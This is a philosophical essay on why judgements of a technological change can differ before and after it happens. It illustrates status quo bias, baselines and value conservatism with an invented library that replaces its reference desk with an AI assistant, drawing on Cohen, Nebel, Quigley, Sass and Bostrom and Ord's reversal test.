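# Judging technological change before and after it happens: how a shifting status quo alters the verdict

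## How judgements made before and after a change can differ

People often oppose a new technology before it arrives, then oppose its removal once they have lived with it. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and officials who evaluate public policy have each studied parts of this pattern. A judgement made before a change happens is a prospective evaluation, and a judgement of the same change made afterwards is a retrospective evaluation. The two may differ for good reasons, because what exists and deserves care has changed, or they may differ because of bias. Anyone deciding whether to keep the technology needs to know which of these explains the difference.

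In an invented example, a town library has a reference desk where three librarians answer visitors' questions. The council proposes to replace the desk with an AI assistant, which residents can use from a screen in the library or from their phones at any hour. At a public meeting most residents oppose the plan, but the council goes ahead. A year later a councillor moves to switch the assistant off and bring the desk back, and most residents oppose that too.

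### Three questions about one change

The two refusals look like a change of mind only if they answer the same question. There are in fact three questions to answer:

- Should we make the change?
- Was it right to make it?
- Should we now undo it?

Undoing a change is a new change with costs and effects of its own, so a view about whether to undo it is a prospective evaluation. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's handbook on evaluation, similarly separates the questions to ask before a policy starts (how should it work, can we pilot it?) from those to ask afterwards (did it work, by how much, at what cost?). It also treats evaluation as evidence for deciding whether to continue a policy or stop it and spend the money elsewhere. A policy that worked can still deserve to end if something better has come along, and one that failed can be too expensive to reverse.

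Suppose we judge the library by how many enquiries it answers well on an average day. The desk answered 60 when the council voted, and the assistant answers 50. The three librarians have since found other work, and a rebuilt desk with new staff would answer about 35 in its first year. A resident who believes that the council could have kept the old desk going opposed the plan because the assistant would answer fewer enquiries than the desk, and now opposes undoing it because a rebuilt desk would answer fewer still. She thinks that the change was a mistake and that undoing it would be another, though her values haven't changed. Her judgements are consistent because keeping a desk and rebuilding one a year later are different options, even though people call both "the desk".

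Her neighbour thought the plan was good from the start, and he also votes against restoration. So the council can learn very little from the vote about whether the original decision was right.

A longer view could also reverse the answer. If the new staff would be back at 60 a day by their third year, a patient resident might accept two poor years and vote to rebuild.

Money also complicates the comparison. Before the change, the price of installing the assistant was a reason against the plan. A year later, the council has spent that money and cannot get it back, and the price of refitting the desk and recruiting librarians is now a reason against going back. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, includes such transition costs among the ordinary good reasons for leaving things as they are. For example, the United States might be better off with the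 metric system, but the cost of switching might still outweigh the benefit. Many philosophers and economists hold that past spending, by contrast, gives no reason to continue a project, though Nebel notes that the philosopher Thomas Kelly dissents. A resident who opposes restoration because "we've paid for the thing now" therefore has a weaker argument than one who points to the cost of recruiting.

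Suppose the same three librarians would come back tomorrow, at no cost, and run the desk exactly as before. Someone who preferred the desk last year and prefers the assistant today can no longer explain the switch by the difference between keeping the desk and rebuilding it. If D is the desk and A the assistant, she seems to hold both D ≻ A and A ≻ D, where ≻ means "is preferred to", and nobody can rationally hold both at once. Nebel describes how the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoid this result. They attach each preference to the state from which the person starts, so she has D ≻_D A when she starts from the desk and A ≻_A D when she starts from the assistant. Economists call this a reference-dependent preference. She does not contradict herself at any single moment, but that consistency alone cannot establish whether she has a good reason to let her starting point count.

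### The status quo and the things in it

The status quo is the state of affairs that exists when someone makes a judgement. It was the desk at the time of the public meeting and the assistant a year later, so a person who leans towards the status quo on both occasions leans first towards the desk and then towards the assistant.

Nebel adds that what counts as the status quo can depend on the respect in which people compare the options. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic formula with a sweeter drink that had done much better in blind taste tests. Buyers objected to losing the old drink, and a buyer's preference may have depended more on the branding than on the taste. In the library, a resident who cares about free help for anyone who asks can see the assistant as the old service in a new form, but for a resident who went to the desk to talk to a person, the old service has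 ended. The Coca-Cola case also shows that people who reject a change do not always reject its reversal, since the company later brought the old formula back with great success.

Nebel defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer a state because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the tendency is irrational, though philosophers have proposed tests for an irrational form of it. On his account, a person shows good evidence of the bias if they would drop the preference on learning that the favoured state was not the status quo. A resident who likes the assistant because it answers at midnight, and who would have liked it just as much when it was only a proposal, does not have the bias.

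The daily count of enquiries measures an amount of value but leaves out the bearers of value, which are the particular people, things, practices and relationships that have it. Say that one of the librarians had spent years helping an elderly man decipher his family's letters. The council could keep the total the same by funding another service of equal worth, but that working relationship would still be over. After a year, the change has created bearers of value too. Some night-shift workers who used the assistant began to compare the answers they got, and they now meet in the reading room on Sundays. Nobody at the public meeting could have counted that group, because it did not exist yet.

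Nebel contrasts valuing something as the particular thing it is with treating it as a mere carrier of value, which any equally good substitute could replace. The contrast comes from Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which uses it to defend value conservatism, the view that there is reason to keep existing valuable things even when something equally good or better could replace them.

### Three baselines

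People who call a change good or bad are comparing its outcome with a baseline. The baseline can be the present state, the earlier state, or what would have happened without the change.

Before anyone mentioned an assistant, the council had decided to cut the library's grant. If the desk had stayed, it would now open only in the mornings and answer about 40 enquiries a day.

| Baseline | In the library | Result |
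| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier state | The full-time desk of a year ago (60) | The assistant, at 50, is 10 worse |
| What would have happened otherwise | The mornings-only desk (40) | The assistant, at 50, is 10 better |
| Present state | The assistant (50) | A rebuilt desk, at 35, would be 15 worse |

At the time of the public meeting, the full-time desk was both the present state and the earlier state. The two differed once the council acted. A resident who says "compared with what we've got" on both occasions is using a different baseline the second time, although her wording is the same.

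Official definitions of "baseline" also differ. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* uses the word for information about the situation before the roll-out. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines it as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". An evaluator could use the same facts to report the assistant as 10 worse than baseline in the British sense and 10 better in the American sense. The British guidance treats comparison with business as usual as a separate task and asks evaluators to document precisely what business as usual consisted of. It also warns that when an AI system makes a new activity possible, there may be nothing to measure from before the roll-out. The library, for example, has no earlier record of questions asked at three in the morning, because it was shut then.

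What would have happened otherwise is the hardest of these states to establish, because nobody observes it. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks a simple before-and-after comparison as a weak way to estimate it, since other things may have changed in between. Using a comparison group is better. Suppose the next town faced the same cuts but kept its desk, enquiries at the two desks had risen and fallen together for years, and the neighbour's desk lost 20 enquiries a day. Subtracting 20 from 60 gives the estimate of 40. That estimate is only as good as the assumption that enquiries at the two libraries would have continued to rise and fall together.

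Philosophers who write about harm have debated the same choice. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline. The treatment helps, but the patient still ends up worse off than before it. If we judge the treatment against the patient's earlier state, we blame the doctor for the effects of the disease. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant, and in the library example the cut to the grant is such a factor.

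Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise also has a weakness, which Immerman illustrates with an example. A man in anger management chokes someone who has annoyed him, but without the training he would have dismembered the victim. The choking harmed the victim even though he is better off than he would otherwise have been. Similarly, if the council's alternative had been to close the whole library, an assistant that sent half its users to the wrong shelf would still compare well. Immerman concludes that the comparison should be with something neutral, which neither helps nor harms, and proposes asking how the person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them.

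Other philosophers still judge harm by comparison with the earlier state. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, argues that an event harms a person if it causes that person to be worse off than before. The causal condition handles the slow decline, because the disease, not the treatment, made the patient worse. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, also finds comparison with the earlier state more plausible than comparison with what would have happened otherwise, though not sufficient by itself. Immerman objects to the causal version too, with a case in which someone pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push caused you to be worse off than a moment before, but it saved your life. Zhou's account, however, concerns harm in some respect rather than harm overall, so the push can count as harming you and still be the right thing to do.

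The library case is similar to that of the skinned knee. If the cuts were certain, residents with the assistant lost 10 enquiries a day compared with the year before, but it spared them a loss of 20. The comparison with the mornings-only desk seems the better way to judge whether the council chose rightly, provided that the council could not avoid the cuts. If the same councillors made the cuts and then bought the assistant, a resident can fairly refuse to treat the cuts as an outside factor. The comparison with the full-time desk still shows what residents lost. Whether to rebuild the desk now depends on how the assistant compares with the desk the town could actually get, which neither figure directly measures.

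### Why the two judgements may diverge

Even if the same people answer both times, so that the result does not depend on who has moved away or stopped using the library, six things could make their later judgement differ from their earlier one.

| Source of divergence | Example from the library |
| --- | --- |
| New information | Residents feared that the assistant would invent planning rules; after a year of checks they know that it seldom does. |
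| A different baseline | A resident who compared the plan with the full-time desk now compares the assistant with the mornings-only desk. |
| A moved rating standard | A resident gives 8 out of 10 to an answer that she would have given 5 when she was used to the librarians. |
| Changed preferences | A man who liked to talk his questions through has come to prefer typing them. |
| New bearers of value | The night-shift workers' Sunday group exists, and its members would lose something if the assistant went. |
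| Rationalisation of what cannot be altered | A resident who is sure that the librarians will never return decides that the desk was never much use. |

Changing a judgement in response to new information is ordinary learning. The resident who feared that the assistant would invent planning rules made a wrong forecast. Her standard, baseline and preferences have not changed, and she would have supported the assistant from the start if she had known how it would perform. Few people would think her change of mind needs explaining or correcting.

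Even so, a year of use teaches residents a great deal about the assistant and almost nothing about how the desk would have done in the same year. Nebel counts uncertainty among the respectable reasons for keeping what one has, with the example of someone satisfied with one make of computer who has never owned another. At the public meeting, residents knew the desk and were uncertain about the assistant, but a year later they know the assistant and would be uncertain about a desk with new staff. A cautious resident could oppose both changes for that reason alone, without having learned anything especially good about the assistant.

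The dispute is about the other five, because in each of them a resident's judgement can change without her having found out that her earlier view of the assistant was false. When the baseline differs, people disagree about what the assistant should be compared with, not about what it does. When the rating standard moves, the library's ratings rise from 5 to 8 even though the answers haven't improved. Researchers call this change in scores a response shift, and it leaves open whether the resident now expects too little or used to expect the wrong things. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what a person has or can get. Some adjustment is sensible, but Nebel recalls the economist Amartya Sen's examples of people in subjection who cope by wanting less, and few would count their contentment in favour of their situation.

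New bearers of value raise a different difficulty. The Sunday group is real and its members would miss it, so a resident who counts it is responding to a fact. But an opponent of the original plan can answer that people will have grown attached to some part of almost any change after a year, even a bad one, so a council could justify whatever it did by waiting. Rationalisation can be hard to recognise, even though it seems the easiest to dismiss. A resident who revises his opinion of the desk only because he cannot have it back may tell the council that people now depend on the assistant, and so may a neighbour with a good reason. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would say if the Sunday group moved happily to a café and no longer needed the assistant, because a neighbour whose reason was the group would then have to reconsider.

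## Arguments for keeping existing things of value, and what they imply after a replacement

In the library case, one resident opposes the assistant because it would end a librarian's work on an elderly man's letters. A year later, another resident defends the assistant because the Sunday group formed around it. Both want to keep something that exists, and value conservatism gives each a reason to do so. Philosophers who accept the view disagree about where that reason comes from, which things it covers, and what happens to it once a replacement has arrived. The last question determines whether a value conservative who opposed the assistant should also oppose going back to the desk.

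### Cohen's argument

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave value conservatism its most influential defence, although he opposed the British Conservative Party all his life. In his *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's essays, Otsuka explains that Cohen developed the argument in response to a proposal that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside money. At one stage Cohen replaced All Souls with an imaginary college because he feared critics would mock him for defending an elite institution he belonged to.

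Suppose a reform would bring All Souls College closer to the standards of a modern research university and make it slightly better overall. As Sass (2021) recounts in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Cohen held that the college could still be right to refuse at least some such reforms.

Cohen's main argument is against treating a valuable thing as a mere carrier of value. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes his example of a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. Cohen argues that if the owner is happy with the exchange, she has treated the first statue as a mere vessel for aesthetic value. But the statue is valuable for its own sake, so she is wrong about the kind of value it has, even if she has measured the amount correctly. Cohen concludes that we have a reason to regret the loss of the statue itself, and the arrival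 of a better one does not remove that reason.

Cohen also thought that people can value a thing because of its special relation to them, as he valued an old pencil eraser that was worth nothing to anyone else. He thought, too, that we must accept some things as given rather than shape everything to our aims. These ideas still allow some replacements. Cohen wrote that the conservative keeps things only "within limits", and a much better replacement can justify the loss.

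The main argument may not protect existing things in particular. Someone can care about individual paintings, rather than the total amount of beauty in the world, without favouring existing paintings over those she could still make. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, recounts Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to paint new pictures and has no particular interest in preserving old ones. Quigley adds that she might destroy one of her own works to make another that she knows will be worth less. She would then be neither maximising value nor conserving what exists.

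Nebel has a similar doubt. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and lose it while acquiring another of hers that matters in the same way. You could accept the exchange calmly without having thought of the first dress as a mere means. Cohen is right that we should care about things and not only about their value, but a conservative still has to explain why that care should favour what already exists.

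### Three versions of value conservatism

Nebel calls Cohen's version existential conservatism. It holds that respect for any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake gives us reason to preserve it. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, uses the name for something broader, an appreciative stance towards the world as we find it.

Cohen's version seems to apply to too many things. A sandcastle can be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to keep it standing forever. Cohen said that it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. One could add that a permanent sandcastle would be worth less, but Nebel replies that anyone who lets it go for that reason is again caring about its value and not about the sandcastle. Similarly, a pleasant sensation is good in itself, but you would have no reason to hesitate to exchange it for one that felt slightly better.

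Scheffler's version, attitudinal conservatism, derives the reason to keep existing things from what valuing involves. To value something is partly to see yourself as having reasons to cherish and protect it, and if the thing is worth valuing, you do have those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a thing that doesn't exist yet. When the council voted, residents could be attached to the desk but not to the assistant, however much they would later come to like it. This need for acquaintance explains the bias towards existing things, which Cohen's argument left unexplained. Scheffler's account also fits the sandcastle case, since people who value sandcastles do so partly because the tide will take them.

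Nebel thinks attitudinal conservatism is too narrow because it covers only what people actually value. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but believes it would be wrong to let either disappear if he could easily prevent it. A defender can answer that the loss would harm the people who do value them. Nebel then imagines a case in which the loss makes way for something that someone who values the thing lost would value even more, leaving that person barely better off. He thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can, and harm to that person cannot explain why. Attachment also cannot explain why we should preserve a wilderness nobody has ever seen. Quigley replies that concern for remote wildernesses is not part of the everyday disposition Cohen set out to explain, so a theory of that disposition need not cover them.

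Nebel proposes his own version, object-affecting conservatism, which starts from what he sees as an error in the philosopher G. E. Moore's view of goodness. Moore thought of goodness as a quantity that people's lives happen to contain, like the mass of an object. If you replace a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object, no mass is lost. Nebel objects that what is good for one person is distinct from what is good for another, so if you die and an equally happy stranger is born, the stranger's good does not make up for your loss.

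Nebel starts with things worth caring about for their own sake. He argues that we have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, lasting longer is good for it. He thinks we have no matching reason to create a replacement, because coming into existence cannot be better for a thing than never existing. Many philosophers hold this about people, and Nebel extends it to other things.

How much this view protects depends on which things can have a good of their own. People clearly can, and Nebel is inclined to include friendships, ecosystems and works of art, though he doesn't insist on it. In the library case, the librarian's work with the elderly man is a better candidate than the desk, because it is easier to see how ending early could be bad for a relationship than for an enquiry service. Quigley doubts that most people care about objects in this way, since many who share Cohen's disposition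 eat factory-farmed pigs, and a pig has a stronger claim to such concern than a painting. If only people and animals qualify, the view offers little protection to colleges and statues.

### The restoration objection

The three versions imply the same verdict on an existing thing they all cover, but different verdicts once someone has replaced it. The table below assumes that each version covers both the desk and the assistant, and that the original librarians could return at no cost.

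| Version | Before the replacement | Just after it | Years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential | Reason to keep the desk | Reason to keep the assistant | Reason to keep the assistant |
| Attitudinal | Reason to keep the desk | Reason to restore the desk, since people are still attached to it | Reason to keep the assistant, if people have grown attached to it |
| Object-affecting | Reason to keep the desk | Reasons on both sides, if the desk would benefit from resuming | Reasons on both sides, unless resuming would no longer benefit the desk |

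On the day the assistant goes live, the desk no longer exists, so an existential conservative loses her conservative reason to favour it and gains one to protect the assistant.

Nebel thinks this is the wrong result, and he gives two examples. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Suppose scholars discover a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes. The fake may well be valuable for its own sake, so an existential conservative has reason to preserve it. But Nebel thinks that if we could destroy it and get Aristotle's book in its place, we would have reason to do so, because we owe our loyalty to the original.

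In the other example, All Souls accepts outside funding, admits undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for small children and becomes a Christian rock record label. Immediately afterwards, the college has a chance to reverse these changes. Nebel is sure that Cohen would support the reversal. But as long as the new All Souls has some value of its own, existential conservatism gives Cohen a reason to preserve it as it is and no reason to bring back the college he loved.

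An existential conservative can answer that some separate principle favours restoration. Nebel concedes that there may be one, but thinks a conservative theory ought to supply it. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his own view favours the new thing, but regarded this as a shortcoming.

Quigley also objects that in these examples the fake is plausibly worth less than Aristotle's book, and the record label less than the old college, so anyone who wants more value, conservative or not, has reason to restore the originals. In a fair test, the replacement would be at least as valuable as the original. Quigley asks us to imagine that someone has changed All Souls for a very small gain in value, and that Cohen could magically restore it by pressing a button. If he should press it, existential conservatism is incomplete.

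The revised example is also a problem for Nebel. The new college now exists and is just as worth caring about as the old one, so object-affecting conservatism implies that we have a reason not to destroy it. Quigley thinks the view should, if anything, favour the new college, because the old one has already suffered the harm of being destroyed.

### A premium for whatever exists

Suppose the library's desk is worth 100 and the assistant 110, in overall value, not enquiries answered, and whichever of them exists earns a premium, k, of 20. Before the change, the council should compare 120 for the desk with 110 for the assistant and keep the desk, because the gain of 10 is smaller than the premium. After the change, it should compare 130 for the assistant with 100 for the desk and keep the assistant. A value conservative can therefore oppose the change and then oppose undoing it, without having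 learned anything new or changed her values.

Let d be the value of the assistant minus the value of the desk. Before the change, the desk wins if 100 + k is greater than 100 + d, which means that d is less than k. After the change, the assistant wins if 100 + d + k is greater than 100, which means that d is greater than −k. So each state is preferred once it exists exactly when

−k < d < k.

With a premium of 20, this happens whenever the assistant is worth more than 80 and less than 120.

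| Value of the assistant | d | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | −30 | 120 against 70: keep the desk | 90 against 100: restore the desk |
| 90 | −10 | 120 against 90: keep the desk | 110 against 100: keep the assistant |
| 110 | 10 | 120 against 110: keep the desk | 130 against 100: keep the assistant |
| 130 | 30 | 120 against 130: install the assistant | 150 against 100: keep the assistant |

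When the difference is 30 in either direction, the premium is too small to change the verdict, which is the same before and after the replacement. The assistant worth 90 is more worrying, because the council should never have installed it, but once it is running, the premium is enough to justify keeping it. Whenever the difference is smaller than k, the verdict depends on which state came first, and critics of status quo bias would ask whether that can be rational.

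The result also depends on which things get a premium. If the assistant is only a tool, it has no value for its own sake, so none of the three versions gives it a premium. The council should then keep an assistant worth 110, because it is better than the desk, but restore the desk if the assistant is worth 90. In general, both refusals are justified when d is greater than minus the premium on the new thing and less than the premium on the old one.

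Attitudinal conservatism makes both premiums change over time. Suppose that residents' attachment to the desk is worth 20 when it closes and falls by one point a month, while their attachment to the assistant starts at zero and rises by one point a month. If the desk is worth 100 and the assistant 110 before attachment is counted, the totals are equal after five months, at 115 each. Before then, residents have more reason to restore the desk, and afterwards they have more reason to keep the assistant. If the assistant is worth only 90, the totals are equal after 15 months, so a council could keep a worse service by delaying the vote beyond that point.

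On the object-affecting version, the desk and the assistant might both have a premium of 20 just after the change. The premiums would then cancel out, and the council should choose whichever is worth more, though it would have a reason to regret either choice.

None of these philosophers offers a way to measure k. Cohen declined to say how much weight his conservative reason should carry, and wrote that philosophers like him care more about a cake's ingredients than their proportions. In the Crooked Timber blog post *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) objects that the relative importance of values is surely a philosophical question. In a comment on the post, Tom Hurka suggests that philosophers can rule out extreme answers but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons.

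The library figures support Harry, because the right decision depends on the size of the premium. The council should install the assistant worth 110 at k = 5 but not at k = 20. Quigley illustrates the bias with a multiplier instead of a fixed sum. Someone who treats familiar things as worth 1.2 times their real value would refuse both to replace the desk with the assistant and to switch back if the assistant were worth between about 83 and 120. With a multiplier of 3, which Quigley calls indefensible, the range would run from about 33 to 300, and a resident used to the assistant could keep defending it even if it were only half as good as the desk.

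### Do we need a premium?

People may want to keep old things without giving any weight to the fact that those things exist. O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that ordinary views about value can explain our judgements about Cohen's examples just as well. He then constructs a case, Mirrored Histories, that he thinks these ordinary views can't explain so easily.

In O'Brien's thought experiment, as Quigley describes it, we compare two histories of the world. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Past and future are both infinite, so the thing exists for equally long in each history, but only the first includes its destruction. If you prefer the second, and have no selfish reason to, your preference supports Cohen. You might selfishly want the thing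 around, so O'Brien stipulates that the person choosing coexists with it for their whole life in either history.

Quigley accepts that O'Brien has isolated a conservative intuition, but doubts that it is strong enough to explain the disposition Cohen thought every sane person has. Someone who said that only the length of time matters would not seem insane. The Mirrored Histories case also has limited bearing on replacement. Closing the desk destroys one thing, and so does scrapping the assistant to bring the desk back, so a dislike of destruction counts against both changes, as the premium does. But the case doesn't show how much better a replacement would have to be.

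Sass considers the simpler explanation that the old thing may be worth more. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is valuable because of its history, which no new pen has. Similarly, the traditions of All Souls may be valuable in themselves and may also raise morale. Someone who always wants the most total value can then agree with Cohen about All Souls without accepting any premium for existing things.

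Suppose the desk's long history adds 15 to its value, bringing it to 115, and set k to zero. The council should still keep the desk, because the assistant is worth only 110. If the council replaces the desk anyway, and the same desk could return a year later with its history intact, the council should bring it back. If the council could only build a new desk with new staff, worth 100, it should keep the assistant. So a resident who would refuse even the original desk cannot justify her refusal by pointing to the desk's history.

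It is hard to test Cohen's view by simply stipulating that the new thing is worth more. Sass notes that people who still want to keep an old building may be judging, whatever the example tells them, that the old building is more valuable. He therefore defends value conservatism by another route, which is to argue that our reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than our reason to create it. He gives these weights for an old thing x and a new thing y:

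| | Reason to preserve | Reason to create |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 98 | 90 |
| y | 95 | 95 |

Under Sass's weights, we have more reason to preserve x while it exists (98) than to create y (95), even though y is worth 5 more than x if value matches our reasons to create things. Once y has replaced x, we have more reason to preserve y (95) than to recreate x (90). Our reason to preserve x is 8 stronger than our reason to recreate it, while our reasons to preserve and create y are equal. The weights therefore support refusing both to replace x and to go back to it only when y is better than x by less than 8. If y were even slightly worse than x, we would have more reason to go back.

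To make the difference plausible, Sass compares an existing cathedral with a proposed theme park. Many people would keep the cathedral even though the town's children have little to do. In a second case, neither exists, and the town can build either the theme park or a cathedral that will one day have the same historical significance. Planning rules would delay the theme park's opening until the new cathedral acquired that significance. He thinks it could be reasonable to keep the cathedral in the first case and build the theme park in the second.

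Sass explains this by respect for a shared heritage. Demolishing the cathedral would show disrespect for it, whereas declining to build a new one would not. Someone who rejects the premium could say that existence itself adds value, but then it ought to add value to theme parks too, and Sass sees no sign that it does. On his account, a cathedral or a war memorial has a strong claim to protection, but an assistant that has been running for a year probably has none.

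### Attachment and the wish to restore

Familiarity could also explain the cathedral example, since people in the town have grown up with the old cathedral and nobody has grown up with the new one. Quigley's own theory is that people become attached to the things they deal with regularly, and that losing them hurts. Some attachments form quickly, as when someone spends a few intense weeks rebuilding a car engine, while attachment to a home usually takes years. The theory also covers Cohen's eraser, because people become attached to things with no special value of their own.

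Attachment survives the loss of its object and then usually fades, so Quigley can explain both why Cohen should restore All Souls the next day and why his successors might leave it alone a century later. Nebel objects that if people can stay attached to a thing through their memories of it, they could presumably become attached to something they have only imagined, and would have a similar reason to create it. Quigley accepts this. He thinks someone who has spent years designing a dream house has a special reason to want that house, and that giving them a slightly better one of a completely different design would be disrespectful. He also accepts that this means his theory is no longer strictly about conserving things.

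We might have an attachment that we should try to lose, so Quigley also has to show that the disposition is worth having. He draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. A person who was always ready to leave their spouse for a slightly improved version would probably be less happy than one who was content. But someone who accepts something as given doesn't compare it with alternatives at all, whereas applying a multiplier of 1.2 requires a comparison. Quigley suggests that the bias could instead determine when we start to deliberate, so that we reconsider what we have only when it causes us enough trouble.

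Quigley sees no conflict between his theory and maximising value, because the pain of losing an attachment is a cost that we can include in the total. The premium of 20 would then be an ordinary cost of the change, and the council could reduce it. If it kept the three librarians on for one morning a week and this reduced the loss to 5, it should install the assistant worth 110. That would not satisfy Cohen, who thought that we have reason to regret the loss of a valuable thing in itself, and that comforting the people who miss it does not remove that reason.

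### Unjust and harmful things

Cohen's premium applies only to things that have value. Nebel similarly points out that preservation might be good for the Nazi Party, but the party is not worth caring about for its own sake, so object-affecting conservatism gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Scheffler's version requires that a thing be worth valuing, so being fond of an injustice is not a reason to keep it.

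Quigley's theory needs more care because people become attached to unjust laws and practices. He says these attachments are real but do not justify keeping what is unjust. The pain of losing an unjust practice still matters morally, even when justice requires the loss. His example is people who settled in suburban housing when it seemed fair and later learn that it is bad for the climate and the distribution of wealth. They did nothing wrong by becoming attached to their way of life, so they may deserve help with the transition, but not the right to block it.

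Suppose the library assistant would be worth 110 if it did not regularly send people who write in Polish to the wrong office, a harm of 40. Its value is then 70, or 90 with the full premium, so the council should bring back a desk worth 100. If the council can instead correct the answers in Polish and keep the assistant, the premium gives it no reason to hesitate, because the fault has no value to preserve.

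## Whether it can be rational to prefer whatever is the status quo

A council that values things more because they already exist can be justified in refusing a change and later refusing to undo it. The same reasoning can also disguise a mere dislike of change, since almost any change destroys something that somebody values. Philosophers have proposed tests for telling the two apart, and economists have worked out what happens to people whose preferences change with their circumstances.

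### The Reversal Test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias more narrowly than Nebel does, as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. This makes the bias a mistake by definition. They suspect that it explains much of the opposition to using technology to improve human abilities, and their main example is intelligence.

Suppose scientists find a safe and affordable way to raise everyone's intelligence by genetic engineering. Many people think this would have bad consequences, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these opponents whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by an equally safe method. Most of them would say no. They must therefore believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction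 would make things worse.

Intelligence can take a wide range of values, and only a few of them can be local optima, so the human average is unlikely to be one. The opponents have to explain why it is. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

The reversal in this test is a reduction in intelligence to below today's level, whereas undoing the enhancement would bring intelligence back down to today's level. A person who opposes the enhancement now and would oppose its removal in thirty years has therefore not yet failed the test.

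Bostrom and Ord think that *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, comes close to applying the reversal test. The council worried about the effects of much longer lives, but it also said that it would not favour shorter ones and did not think the present lifespan ideal. It dropped the subject without explaining why a change in either direction would be bad. The philosopher Michael Sandel may do better. He opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they cannot control, and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children. He would welcome less influence, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of status quo bias.

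The reversal test applies to a quantity that can go up or down, such as a reference desk's opening hours, but not to the choice between the desk and an AI assistant. If the desk opens for 40 hours a week, a resident who opposes both 35 and 45 can pass the test by explaining that 35 would shut out schoolchildren in the late afternoon and 45 would take money from the children's books. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

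### Answers that pass

Transition costs are one good reason to prefer the status quo. Bostrom and Ord imagine an intervention that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, and nobody would gain much if everyone grew, so it is reasonable to oppose the change without thinking that today's height is ideal.

Bostrom and Ord doubt that transition costs justify keeping human intelligence at its current level. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula and people might need harder games, but society would bear these costs once and enjoy the benefits permanently. If the transition cost 50 and the benefits were worth 5 a year, the benefits would equal the cost after ten years. They admit that nobody can list and value every such cost, so a biased person could still exaggerate the total.

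Uncertainty can also be a good reason to prefer the status quo, but only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Suppose that a change has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise brings a gain of 5. Its expected value is 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, so we should reject it. If the gain were 20, the expected value would be 18 − 10 = 8, and the same risk would be worth taking. Bostrom and Ord add that people find it easier to picture disasters than unfamiliar benefits. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an extinct relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, when its members could hardly have foreseen literature or humour.

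An opponent might also appeal to evolution. Natural selection has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. It is less likely to have given us the best level of intelligence for modern life, because a larger brain needed more food when food was scarce, and reading and arithmetic did not matter on the savanna. Evolution also favours traits that help us reproduce, and these may not make our lives go well.

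Others hold that we should benefit people who will exist anyway, and that we have no duty to create people with better lives. But Bostrom and Ord point out that it would be foolish for an existing person to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent. If a small loss would be bad for her, anyone who denies that a small gain would be good for her needs to explain why. They concede that a very large gain might turn her into a different person. Their test is also less decisive about large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum.

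Failing the test is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it. A resident may have a good reason she cannot put into words, and a more articulate neighbour may invent one afterwards. The test also covers only consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to alter embryos, whatever the results, can reject both changes without claiming that the present level of intelligence is best.

### Can a reason to preserve things pass?

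Nebel thinks value conservatism offers another answer. Raising and lowering intelligence would both damage existing ways of life, so a value conservative has some reason to oppose each.

Suppose that each extra point of intelligence brings benefits worth 3, and that a change of one point in either direction does harm worth 5 by disrupting existing ways of life. Raising intelligence by a point then makes things worse by 2, and lowering it by a point makes things worse by 8, because society also loses the benefits. The same is true from any starting level. The conservative therefore doesn't need a coincidence to explain why the current level is a local optimum, because on her view any level becomes one once society is there.

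A critic can reply that this answer is too convenient, since it would have protected whatever level people happened to be at. But the protection is limited. If the benefits of 3 arrive every year and the disruption happens once, the benefits outweigh the disruption by the second year. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons to raise intelligence may be stronger than the reason to preserve what exists. He also warns that people may use the conservative principle as a rationalisation. We can reasonably ask a conservative which practices the change would destroy and how much they matter. In the library case, a resident who describes the Sunday group has a better answer than one who speaks of "our way of life".

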